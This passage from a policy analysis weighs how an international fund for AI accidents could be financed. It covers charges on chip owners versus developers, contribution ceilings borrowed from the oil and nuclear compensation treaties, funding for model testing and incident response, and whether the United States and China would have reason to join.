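The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that develop the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. A charge on owners would reach developers only through higher rents, and a careful developer would pay as much per chip as a careless one. Charging developers directly would tie the charge more closely to the risk but would leave out much of the computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the leading developers use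 less than half of the total, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow quickly.

A ceiling per company would also reward mergers, because two companies that each pay the maximum of 10 would owe only 10 in total after merging. Bills would be harder to calculate because outside investors own part of some data centres. Epoch assigns these data centres informally, which is good enough for research, but companies would challenge a bill calculated that way.

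### The fund compared with possible losses

The largest coverage limit in the oil funds, 750 million SDR, is worth about $1 billion. If the AI fund aimed to raise the same amount, it would raise $550 million in the central case if the amount cut off by the ceiling were lost, and $1 billion if that amount were redistributed. Both are well above the roughly $161 million in the worldwide nuclear fund.

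Published estimates of AI losses are scarce. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario with about $100 billion of direct damage, which could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The scenario is a warning rather than a forecast. The fund would pay 0.55 per cent of the direct damage if the amount cut off by the ceiling were lost, or 1 per cent if it were redistributed.

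If the fund paid for all the direct damage, the United States would owe $30 billion even with its ceiling and full redistribution. That is about 40 times its annual bill for the UN regular budget. China would owe $28 billion and the others $42 billion. A share ceiling alone would therefore not make a large fund affordable, and parliaments would probably insist on a maximum in dollars as well.

A $1 billion international fund might also be small next to private insurance. Trout and colleagues think that a single business could buy several billion dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers work together. Such a fund would be most useful to victims whom private insurance doesn't compensate, for example when the responsible company is bankrupt or can't be identified.

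### Paying for prevention

Governments could instead pool money to test models and respond to incidents. The ceiling would differ mainly because members would vote on a budget in advance and so would not face an unknown bill after an accident.

Losing the amount above the ceiling would harm this kind of fund sooner than a compensation fund. A compensation fund runs short only after an accident, but a testing programme with a $200 million budget and the central case's shares would receive only $110 million every year. Redistributing the lost amount would preserve the full budget, as it does at the UN, but would raise the others' combined bill from $20 million to $84 million.

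UN rates are a better base for funding prevention because countries with no AI industry also benefit from fewer accidents. At these rates, the United States would pay $44 million, China $40 million and the others $116 million. If losses from AI fall on countries roughly in proportion to their incomes, each would pay roughly in proportion to its benefit, as Olson and Zeckhauser recommended for alliances. The UN rates already cap each country's share at 22 per cent, so the fund would not need another ceiling.

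A small reduction in risk would be enough to cover such a programme's cost. If the programme lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, it would save an average of $200 million a year, equal to its cost. If the United States would bear a quarter of the damage, it would save $50 million a year, slightly more than its contribution. If the United States had to contribute three quarters of the budget, or $150 million, it would lose by joining unless the programme reduced the risk much more.

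Incident response is less predictable than testing. The $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face requested after the July 2026 break-in would use up half the annual budget. Members could build up a reserve for such costs and limit how much they pay each year to refill it. The programme would still depend heavily on two payers, and it would lose 22 per cent of its income if the United States withheld its contribution.

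### Whether rivals would join

Rival states would compare what they pay with what they expect to receive. Suppose AI accidents harm countries in proportion to their share of world income, which is about 25 per cent for the United States, 18 per cent for China and 57 per cent for the others. If the fund divides its payouts in the same way, each member's average gain or loss is:

| | United States | China | All others |
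|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | −50 | +3 | +47 |
| Cut-off amount lost | −16 | −5 | +21 |
| Cut-off amount redistributed | −5 | −10 | +15 |

Redistribution makes the fund much more acceptable to the United States but turns China's small gain into a loss. China would be paying mainly because the United States had negotiated a lower contribution, which would be hard to defend in Beijing. If the amount cut off by the ceiling is lost instead of redistributed, China does better and the United States does worse, and neither rule gives both countries a financial reason to join.

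They might join for other reasons. The British government accepted a net cost in the nuclear fund mainly for the treaty's legal rules, and the United States might do the same if an AI treaty protected its developers from lawsuits in many countries. Basing contributions on computing capacity would be particularly difficult for China, because declaring all its chips would mean admitting how many had evaded American export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total an unanswered question, and Chinese officials may prefer that it stay unknown.

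The fund would be much smaller if either the United States or China stayed out. Without China, and if any amount above the ceiling were lost, the American ceiling would fall to 25.5, which is 30 per cent of the remaining 85, and the fund would collect 35.5 instead of 55. Without the United States, China would pay 7 and the others 10, for a total of 17.

The ceilings in the oil and nuclear treaties loosen or expire as the pools grow, on the expectation that new members will reduce the largest member's share. That would not work well for AI, because the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power and would still have that share after every country had joined. If the ceiling then expired, the American contribution would jump from 30 per cent of the total to about 75 per cent.

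Copying the nuclear convention's schedule would also make the ceiling rise too quickly. The convention could take effect with 400,000 units of reactor capacity, and its ceiling rises by 6 percentage points once members have a million units, 2.5 times as many. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year. At that rate, an AI fund with the same schedule would raise the American ceiling from 30 to 36 per cent within a year, even if no new country joined. In less than two and a half years, the ceiling would pass 75 per cent and no longer protect the United States.

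Linking the ceiling to the number of members would avoid this. If the addition to the UN rate rose from 8 to 14 points once every country had joined, the central fund would collect 61 if the amount above the ceiling were lost. If that amount were redistributed, the United States would pay 36, China 34 and the others 30 instead of 42. The smaller countries would have a good reason to recruit new members, but the United States and China would pay more as the fund grew and might prefer to keep it small.
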